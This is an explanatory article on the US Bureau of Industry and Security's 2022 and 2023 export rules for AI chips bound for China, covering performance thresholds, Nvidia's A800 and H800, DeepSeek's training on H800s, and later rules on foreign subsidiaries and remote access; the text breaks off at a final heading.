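# The October 2023 US Rule on AI Chip Exports to China

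## The October 2022 limits and the chips built to fit them

On 17 October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that rewrote its limits on exports of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. BIS had set the first limits a year earlier, and the American chip designer Nvidia had responded by making two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, that fell just outside those limits. The new rule covered both chips.

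BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its main tool is the export licence, which permits a seller to ship a particular item to a particular buyer. Most goods do not need one. Exporters check whether an item does in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code, a technical description, the reasons for control and the countries concerned. If a chip falls even slightly short of the numbers in the description, the entry does not cover it, and the exporter can ship it without a licence unless another restriction applies, such as one on the buyer.

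The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the first limits on AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October. The rule added entry 3A090 for advanced chips and a companion entry for computers containing them. Exporters needed a licence to send these items to China, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless it saw a strong reason to approve. BIS justified this near-ban by citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

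The October 2022 rule and its successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), are both interim final rules. A US agency often collects comments on a proposed rule before making it law. An interim final rule becomes law first, and the agency may amend it after receiving comments. Several companies and associations objected to this order. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers. It had consulted its technical advisory committees beforehand, but the wider industry could comment on the wording only afterwards.

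### Training, inference and two kinds of bandwidth

The 2022 test is hard to understand without knowing what AI chips are used for, which includes training and inference. A large language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those parameters by passing enormous quantities of text through the model. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question.

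Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together and constantly exchanging intermediate results. A chip's interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. When it is low, expensive processors sit idle until that data arrives. Memory bandwidth, by contrast, is how quickly data can move between a chip and the memory attached to it (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

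Inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, as engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read back a stored record of the conversation so far. The chip does little arithmetic on each byte it reads, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it can produce tokens. Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's best datacentre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

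Fast links also matter for running large models, because these too are spread across many chips. Zhao and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek's model could in theory produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user over a network carrying 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per chip, compared with roughly 1,200 over links of 900 GB/s. Still, fast links matter most for large training runs, so a regulator who wanted to restrict training but not ordinary computing had some reason to consider limiting link speed.

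### A test with two conditions

BIS did look at them. Entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

transfer rate to and from other chips ≥ 600 GB/s, **and**

bit length × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4800

The transfer rate was the total across all of the chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions. It did not include memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its working memory. BIS also covered any chip "programmable to have" the forbidden rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rule by slowing fast links with a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

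The second condition multiplied a chip's operations per second by bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so a chip performs more operations per second as bit length falls. Multiplying the two puts different formats on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4800. If a chip supported several formats, the highest product counted. Exporters were to use the best figures in the manufacturer's brochure, excluding those inflated by assuming that many of the numbers in a calculation are zero and can be skipped.

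The entry's weakness was that a chip had to meet both conditions to need a licence under 3A090, so a designer could avoid the requirement by making a chip that missed one of them. A chip with links of 590 GB/s was outside 3A090 whatever its computing power. At the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the computing power of an unrestricted chip could have doubled about every seventeen months without the exporter ever needing a licence under 3A090, as long as its links stayed slow enough.

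### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's datasheet for the A100, which launched in 2020, lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying either figure by its bit length gives 4,992, about 4 percent above the threshold. The chip's NVLink connections, Nvidia's own high-speed links between chips, run at 600 GB/s, exactly the other threshold. Because the A100 matches both limits so closely, BIS very probably based them on this chip.

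Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the same 312 and 624 trillion operations for the A800, and the same memory bandwidth of 2,039 GB/s in the version for dense servers. The links run at 400 GB/s, which is also the speed in Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version of the A800. Adding the 64 GB/s that the A100 can exchange over the standard connection to the rest of the server would bring the total to 464 GB/s, still under the 600 GB/s limit. So the A800 could calculate as fast as the A100, which BIS had restricted, but it needed no licence under 3A090.

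Nvidia could instead have satisfied the test by cutting the A100's computing power by only 4 percent. The newer H100 had computing power far above 4800, so the obvious choice was to slow its links. According to Zhao and colleagues, the H800 is similar to the H100 except that its NVLink bandwidth is 400 GB/s instead of 900 and its performance on 64-bit arithmetic is lower. They attribute both changes to regulatory compliance. The 64-bit cut cannot have helped with 3A090, which counted only the chip's best format. It may have been meant for other limits in the same regulations, such as the definition of a supercomputer, which BIS set partly in 64-bit operations. The cut matters little for AI, since training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

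Nvidia thus cut the A100's link speed by a third to make the A800, and the H100's by a little over half to make the H800. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)*, a study of how governments might police a treaty on AI, also proposes limiting links to block training while permitting inference, but its cut is much larger. It would reduce communication between small groups of chips from something like 400 gigabits per second to 1 megabit per second, to make large training runs perhaps a hundred times slower.

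### What the slower links cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published a good deal about working with H800s. The main document, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), describes a language model that the company trained on 2,048 of them.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. This reduces arithmetic but increases traffic between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each token's data has to travel to them. DeepSeek's servers each held eight chips. Data moved within a server over NVLink, the connection that Nvidia had slowed, and between servers over InfiniBand, a separate networking technology. DeepSeek fitted each server with eight InfiniBand adapters to make up for some of the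 lost NVLink speed.

The engineers then designed the model to suit this hardware. Each token goes to 8 of 256 specialised experts, which are spread over eight servers during training. Without a limit, a token's data might have to cross the slower InfiniBand network between servers up to eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The data crosses once to each server, then moves between chips within it over NVLink, which was about four times as fast as a single InfiniBand connection even after Nvidia reduced its speed.

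The chips still had to exchange a lot of data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a ratio of computation to communication of roughly one to one, so a naive schedule would have left the chips idle much of the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip process one batch of data while another is in transit. This avoided most of the delay, but handling the communication took up 20 of the 132 processor units on each H800, about 15 percent.

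Only part of this was due to export controls. The heavy traffic was mainly between servers, so a cluster of H100s with the same InfiniBand network would have faced it too. The clearest effect of the slower NVLink is that DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single matrix calculations between chips and needs very fast links. Zhao and colleagues attribute that choice to the H800's limited bandwidth. The earlier technical report gives a slightly different account, in which memory savings made the technique unnecessary.

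The full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, and its main phase finished in under two months. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs. In the company's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of 2024. Good engineers could evidently train a model close to the best available at the time on chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits.

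DeepSeek reported no matching run on H100s, so how much sooner it would have finished on them is unknown. *Rethinking LLM Advancement (2025)* compares DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. The comparison is informative about model design but gives almost no evidence of how much the slower links mattered. The Llama model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that it needs 2,448 billion operations per token in training, against 250 billion for DeepSeek-V3. That is nearly ten times as many, close to the elevenfold gap in hours. DeepSeek also did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed over 16-bit.

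The size of the cluster is another reason for caution, because slower links might have hurt more in a larger one. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" held it to just over two thousand. The remark also suggests that the number of chips was a bigger problem for DeepSeek than their link speed. This agrees with a comment by its chief executive, reported in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money.

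### Why BIS changed the test

BIS had none of this evidence in October 2023, fourteen months before DeepSeek published its report. The agency relied on press and other open reporting, public comments and material from the intelligence agencies. BIS wrote that it had learned from these sources that certain chips not covered by the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those that were. The passage does not name the A800 or H800 and gives no measurements, but the description fits them well, and DeepSeek's later experience supports it as far as a single training run can. BIS was also worried about reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries.

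The old test was also hard to apply. BIS received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rule, and several concerned the calculation in 3A090. One commenter pointed out that neither BIS nor the industry had a consistent definition of an "operation", although the performance figure depended on counting operations. Another called the calculations unclear and asked for a formula. A third asked how to treat programmable chips, which have no fixed computing capability until someone configures them. A fourth asked how to add up the transfer rate.

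BIS conceded the ambiguity. It considered writing a practical guide to the old calculation but, after talks with its technical advisers, decided to change the entry itself. The 2023 text defines a chip's "total processing performance" more exactly and adds a measure of performance relative to the chip's area. Neither measure depends on the speed of the links. In its reply to the question about transfer rates, BIS stated that it "retains this parameter", but the revised conditions for 3A090, eleven pages later, contain no transfer rate. According to a legal summary in the National Law Review, the new rule removes interconnect bandwidth as a criterion.

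## How the October 2023 rule measures a chip

The revised entry 3A090 measures computing power by one kind of calculation, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Training and running a neural network consist mostly of this step. The notes to the 2022 entry had also mentioned "bit-manipulation operations", a term that one commenter thought could include any kind of data processing. Counting only multiply-accumulates removed that ambiguity.

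### Total processing performance

BIS defines a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that the chip could perform per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Datasheets already include that doubling, so an exporter can usually multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 8 bits, which its datasheet would give as 600 trillion operations, has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8 = 4800. So does a chip that performs 150 trillion at 16 bits.

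The rule uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, or the longer bit length if the two differ. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers but keeps the running total in 32 bits therefore counts as an 8-bit chip. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

As in 2022, a chip's TPP is its highest result in any number format, and exporters use "dense" figures, which do not assume that the chip can skip zeros. In Lenovo Press's specifications, the A800 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, which gives 1,248, and 624 trillion at 8 bits, which gives its TPP of 4,992. The 8-bit figure that assumes skipped zeros would give 9,984.

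### Performance density

BIS kept the 2022 threshold of 4800. If that had been the only limit, a manufacturer could have got around it by making smaller chips. For example, it could have divided the design of an 800-square-millimetre die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) with a TPP of 4800 into two 400-square-millimetre dies, each with a TPP of 2400. Neither would have needed a licence, and a buyer who connected the two would have had about as much computing power as the original die provided.

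BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The original die has a density of 4800 ÷ 800 = 6. Each half also has a density of 6 (2400 ÷ 400), because dividing the die reduces its computing power and area by the same proportion. To lower the density, the manufacturer has to use more silicon for the same computing power, which costs money. A US official told reporters that the aim was to prevent "chiplet workarounds", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. Chiplets are small dies that work together in place of one large die.

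The applicable area includes only logic dies, which do the calculating, and only those with non-planar transistors. In a non-planar transistor, the part that carries the current stands up from the silicon instead of lying flat in it. Manufacturers have used this design for their most advanced processors since the 2010s. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's density cheaply by adding memory or a large die with older, planar transistors. Adding empty space to an advanced die would still lower the density, but that space is expensive.

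With these two measures BIS set up two tiers. A chip belongs to a tier if it satisfies either of that tier's rows:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers the datacentre chips that worried BIS most. The lower tier covers weaker chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems.

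The table also determines how powerful a datacentre chip can be without falling into either tier. If its TPP is between 1600 and 2400, its density has to stay below 3.2. A chip with a TPP just under 2400 therefore needs a die larger than 2400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimetres. From 2400 upwards, the density has to stay below 1.6, so the die has to be larger than 1,500 square millimetres at a TPP of 2400 and larger than 3,000 at a TPP just under 4800.

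Standard chipmaking equipment can print a single die of up to about 858 square millimetres. A die of a little over 750 square millimetres is large but practical, while 3,000 would require at least four dies in one product. The realistic limit for an unrestricted datacentre chip is therefore a TPP just under 2400, half the old threshold. Nvidia later designed the H20 to stay below this limit.

The rule sets no density limit for chips with a TPP below 1600. If the manufacturer in the example cut its die into four, each piece would have a TPP of 1200 and need no licence under 3A090, although its density would still be 6. Three chips just under 1600 would have a combined TPP of almost 4800. BIS left the workaround possible but made it less attractive, since a buyer now has to connect more, weaker chips to get the same computing power.

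### Where real chips fall

On the day BIS released the rule, Nvidia (2023) told investors that it covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, among others. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*, from that November, adds the L4. Neither document gives the tier of each chip, but specifications are enough to work it out:

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Tier |
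|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 814 | about 19 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 1,940 | about 295 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| L40 | 2,896 | 608 | 4.8 | 3A090.b |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 608 | 8.7 | 3A090.a |

The H800 figure is an estimate that assumes the chip has the same 8-bit speed as the H100, about 1,980 trillion operations per second. The exact number matters little here, because in a filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*, Nvidia placed both the H800 and the A800 among products with a TPP of 4800 or more.

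Both chips had therefore already exceeded the old computing limit of 4800, so removing the condition on links was enough to make them need a licence. They also exceed the new density threshold of 5.92, but they would have needed a licence without it. Export Compliance Daily wrote that, according to officials, the density threshold would capture the two chips. The official it quotes directly said only that the chips would be restricted under the new parameters, which is correct.

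The L4, a small card that draws 72 watts, is a better example of what density adds. Nvidia advertises 485 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that assumes the chip can skip zeros. The dense figure is half that, which gives a TPP of about 1,940, well under 4800. But the die is also small, so the density is about 6.6, which puts the L4 in the upper tier.

The L40 has about 50 percent more computing power than the L4 but belongs to the lower tier, because its die is twice as large. The L40's TPP is based on the 362 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second listed in Cisco's *NVIDIA L40 GPU*. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, uses the same die design, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090*. But the specification table *RTX 4090*, on the chip-rental site Vast.ai, lists 660.6 trillion dense operations per second for this card, almost twice the L40's figure. BIS tells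 exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer claims for a product, so two products with the same die design can fall into different tiers.

### Gaming chips and the notification system

Chips for games, laptops and cars are getting faster too, and BIS did not want to restrict more of them every year. Note 2 to the entry therefore exempts a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and it is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The density limits do not apply to such a chip. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,700 can have a die of any size, whereas a datacentre chip with the same TPP would need a die larger than 2,900 square millimetres to fall outside both tiers.

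Under this wording, a chip loses the exemption if its maker designs or markets it for datacentres. Because the test depends on the maker's intent, a buyer can still put gaming cards in a datacentre, but the ceiling of 4800 limits how powerful each card can be.

The RTX 4090 is above that ceiling, so the exemption does not cover it. It may qualify for Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a new licence exception that lets exporters ship certain controlled chips without a licence if they meet its conditions. NAC covers datacentre chips in the lower tier, such as the L40, and non-datacentre chips with a TPP of 4800 or more. It excludes datacentre chips in the upper tier, including the A800, H800 and L4.

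To use NAC for a sale to China, the exporter first needs a written purchase order, except for commercial samples. It then notifies BIS through the agency's online filing system. One notice covers several shipments under the same order if the exporter files it before the first. BIS and the other export control agencies have 25 calendar days to review it. If no agency objects, the exporter receives a confirmation number on the twenty-fifth day and enters it in the government's export records. If BIS does not approve the notice, the exporter needs a licence. Sales to military users or for military purposes never qualify for NAC.

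An official told Export Compliance Daily and other reporters that NAC is a quicker procedure for "gray-zone" chips. NAC also gives BIS early information about which of these chips China is buying, and a chance to stop a sale.

### Objections from industry

Companies had complained that the 2022 rule was too complex and covered too much. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that only specialists could understand the rule but said it had simplified the calculation in 3A090. A member of Congress passed on a company's warning that the rule was overly broad and that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take the lost sales. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting American firms at a disadvantage and intended the controls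 to be as focused as possible.

Another commenter objected that a computer fell under the controls if it contained even one restricted chip. BIS kept that provision because exporters could otherwise evade the limits by shipping chips inside larger machines. It gave way on some other points of scope, confirming that the entry for computers does not apply to network routers, security appliances or DNA sequencers.

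The new rule immediately drew similar criticism. On 17 October the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, was still studying the text but warned that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm the industry and send foreign customers elsewhere. Robert Atkinson, head of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued that American firms would lose profits they would otherwise spend on research. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the government did not want to be "more restrictive than necessary" and planned to update the rules at least once a year.

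Atkinson's argument does not fit Nvidia's position at the time very well. Nvidia reported that sales of the newly restricted products to China and the other affected countries had made up 20 to 25 percent of its datacentre revenue. It expected those sales to fall sharply, but growth elsewhere to more than offset the loss. Firms with less demand for their chips would have found the lost sales harder to replace.

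The complaint about breadth is stronger. The L4, for example, is poorly suited to training a large model because it has only 24 gigabytes of memory and a connection of 64 gigabytes per second (GB/s), yet it faces tighter limits than the more powerful L40. Performance density also tends to rise as manufacturers fit more transistors into the same area, so small datacentre chips with a TPP of at least 1600 are likely to reach the upper tier even if nobody would choose them for training.

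BIS acknowledged that the limits might need revision and asked for comments, due by 18 December 2023, on how to cover only chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems. It also asked for a more specific definition of "not designed or marketed" for datacentres, which determines whether many products need a licence. The rule has smaller drafting errors too. Note 3 to the entry, for example, refers to a Note 4 that does not exist.

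### A possible exemption for chips that cannot form large clusters

In the rule, BIS also returned to the idea of limiting communication between chips. It asked whether manufacturers could build hardware that works normally in small groups but cannot be used in a large training cluster. Such products might then be exempt from 3A090, no matter how powerful the individual chips are.

In BIS's example, a manufacturer would sell a fixed set of up to about 256 AI chips, with their ordinary processors and network cards. The chips would communicate at full speed within the set, but the set's traffic with the outside could not exceed 1 GB/s in at least one direction, sending or receiving. Shared among 256 chips, that is about 4 MB/s each, less than a ten-thousandth of the 50 GB/s per chip that DeepSeek's engineers used in their calculations for a network between servers.

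Each device would carry a secret cryptographic key in tamperproof hardware and use it to prove to the others that it belonged to the set, so that a buyer could not connect more chips. The 2022 test had no comparable protection. It measured only the speed of a single chip's links, so a buyer could connect as many A800s or H800s as it could obtain. BIS had not settled on a design. It wanted proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of their cost, time to market and customer demand.

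### When the limits took effect

The US government published the rule in the Federal Register, its official journal, on 25 October 2023, with an effective date of 17 November. The limits took effect sooner for Nvidia's most powerful datacentre chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) describes a filing in which Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it on 23 October that the licence requirement applied immediately to datacentre products with a TPP of 4800 or more. Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected.

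The L4, L40 and RTX 4090 are not on that list, as their specifications would suggest. The L4 and L40 have a TPP below 4800, and the RTX 4090 is a gaming card. A likely reason for the hurry is the risk of stockpiling, which BIS cited in the new rule to defend the short notice it gave in 2022. The original date would have given Chinese buyers another 25 days to take delivery of A800s and H800s without a licence.

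## Which countries and companies the rule reaches

Under the October 2022 rule, whether an exporter needed a licence depended mainly on where the chip was going. An exporter needed one to ship an A100 to China, and later to Macau, but not to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The subsidiary could then smuggle the chip into China, or install it in a local datacentre and let engineers in China use it over the internet.

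In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to countries from which it feared chips would go on to China. It also began to take into account where the buyer had its headquarters, because it was worried about Chinese companies "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to train AI models there.

### Licences for more countries

BIS groups countries by the risks it sees in exporting to them. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 contains those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo. China is in all three. The license requirement for 3A090 chips had applied to exports to China and Macau, and the new rule extended it to every country in these groups except those also in A:5 or A:6, which contain US allies and other partners. The newly covered countries included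 Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both in D:4, and Vietnam, in D:1. Israel is also in D:4 but was exempt because it is in A:6.

BIS justified the extension by the risk of diversion to China. It had no general objection to AI chips in Saudi or Vietnamese datacentres, so it planned to approve most applications for them unless the buyer was Chinese:

| Destination | Buyer with headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or D:5 | Any other buyer |
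|---|---|---|
| Macau or a D:5 country | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Other D:1 or D:4 country, not in A:5 or A:6 | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of approval |
| Rest of the world | Licence | No licence under these provisions |

A licence application, like a NAC notice, lets BIS learn of a sale while it can still stop it. But it also means paperwork and delay for buyers with no connection to China. BIS has since relaxed the top-row policy for some products, and from 15 January 2026 it has reviewed certain sales to China and Macau case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

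The country groups only roughly matched the risk of diversion, because BIS had drawn them up around older concerns such as missiles and arms embargoes. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand were in none of the three D groups, and Singapore was in A:6. Exporters could therefore keep shipping the most powerful chips to local companies in all four countries without a licence.

### The headquarters test in three cases

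In the rest of the world, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a 3A090 chip is for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement just by not asking questions.

If a Chinese cloud company's German subsidiary orders H100s for a datacentre in Frankfurt, it needs a licence because its parent is in China. A German-owned company could buy the same chips without one. Putting an Irish holding company between the subsidiary and its parent would not change this, since the test depends on where the ultimate parent is based. The test does not clearly cover a company headquartered in Singapore that has Chinese founders or minority investors.

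If a locally owned company in the UAE ordered the same H100s, the exporter would need a licence because the UAE is in D:4, but BIS would presumably grant it. If the company were a subsidiary of the Chinese cloud firm, BIS would presumably refuse. The exporter could sell the local company weaker chips that qualify for the NAC exception without getting a licence or notifying BIS in advance.

The October 2023 rule did not stop a Singapore cloud company with no Chinese parent from buying H100s and renting them to an AI lab in Beijing. The chips would stay in Singapore under a non-Chinese owner, and BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

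The Beijing lab could thus rent from another owner the same computing power it would have got from its own subsidiary. One argument for treating rental more leniently is that the provider can watch for misuse and end the service, while a chip in China is out of reach. But this is little protection against a training run. The main phase of DeepSeek-V3's training took less than two months, and a lab that rents chips for that long keeps the finished model. BIS knew about the problem in 2023 and asked for comments on cloud providers, but it took another three years to restrict them.

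### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but contractors in Taiwan manufacture them, and many never pass through the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to a chip made abroad if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment derives from such technology. Advanced chip factories depend on American equipment, so in practice that rule covers almost any chip described in 3A090.

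The 2022 version of the rule applied to chips going to China or Macau. In 2023 BIS extended it to the same D-group countries as the licence requirement, and to anywhere in the world when the chip is for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule applies if such a company is a party to the transaction, for example as the purchaser or an intermediate recipient, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by paying for chips and having a foreign partner take delivery. BIS also required American exporters to state on the invoice whether a chip belongs to 3A090.a or 3A090.b, so that foreign companies know the chip's classification before they resell it.

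A Chinese company that uses American software to design a chip that meets 3A090 may also need a licence to send the design to a foundry outside China (a foundry manufactures chips for other companies).

This is difficult for foundries in practice, because the customer knows much better than they do how fast the finished chip will run. BIS gave them a warning sign that is easier to check: a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory dies that exchange data very quickly with the processor). The A100 meets this test, with high-bandwidth memory and about 54 billion transistors. The RTX 4090 has about 76 billion transistors but would not meet it, because it uses ordinary graphics memory.

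If a foundry knows that an order meets both criteria, and the rule covers the customer or destination, it should assume that it probably needs a licence. It can ask the customer for more information to show otherwise. It can also apply for a licence to get BIS's view, though the agency encourages foundries to resolve the question themselves first. The process relies heavily on the customer's honesty, since a foundry that makes only the processor may not know what memory another contractor will attach to it.

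BIS later shifted more of the burden to manufacturers. Its Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 presumes that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a and are for datacentres, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer or the manufacturer overcomes the presumption in another way. BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

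On the day it released the October 2023 rule, BIS also added two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their affiliates to the Entity List, 13 entities in all. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence even for goods that other buyers in the same country can get freely. The listing applied from 17 October, a month before most of the new chip limits, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes. Foreign foundries also needed a licence to send finished chips to these companies. Chinese customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia would look for domestic alternatives, and the listing made those harder to manufacture.

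### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required authorisation to export advanced AI chips to any country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes both an exception for 18 allied countries and allocations that limited how much computing power other countries could import. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

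The announcement created confusion about the headquarters test. The Diffusion Rule had moved the test for 3A090.a chips into its new worldwide licence requirement but had not moved the test for the weaker 3A090.b chips. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence for H100s, although it clearly still needed one for L40s.

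The Bureau of Industry and Security answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the bureau still enforced the test for both tiers, because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) called this a clarification of requirements "in place since 2023". By contrast, NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* blames the Commerce Department for creating an opening in May 2025, though it says it is unclear how many chips went through.

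BIS has the better legal argument, since it never repealed the test. But it had announced that it would not enforce the rule that now contained the test, and for a year it left exporters unsure what that meant. The guidance also allowed "bona fide operators" of datacentres to keep using the chips they had, but Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it did not define the term.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

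BIS dealt with rented chips in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that 3A090 chips, or computers containing them, will go into a datacentre that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule covers datacentres anywhere outside the United States, whatever the owner's nationality.

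Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPPs. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* gives a similar figure of roughly 750, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. If a foreign provider had rented out DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, they would have come to about 32 million, well over the limit.

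The threshold applies to a single datacentre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster explain that the control also covers later changes of use. If the Singapore company bought its H100s for local customers and later wanted to rent a thousand of them to the Beijing lab, it would need a licence, even though the original sale was legal. Datacentres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

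BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show to users. According to TechPowerUp, the exception does not cover systems that generate text, images, video or code. Chinese shopping and video companies can therefore keep renting chips abroad for an important part of their business, but someone has to check that they do not use those chips to train language models.

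A later rule creates a second obstacle for the Singapore company. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule.

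A Chinese lab can still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. That would work better for inference, where each site can answer its own users, than for a large training run. The lab may also be able to use chips in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can legally build datacentres there and use them from abroad. Export controls fit this case poorly because the chips never leave the country.

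### Megaspeed

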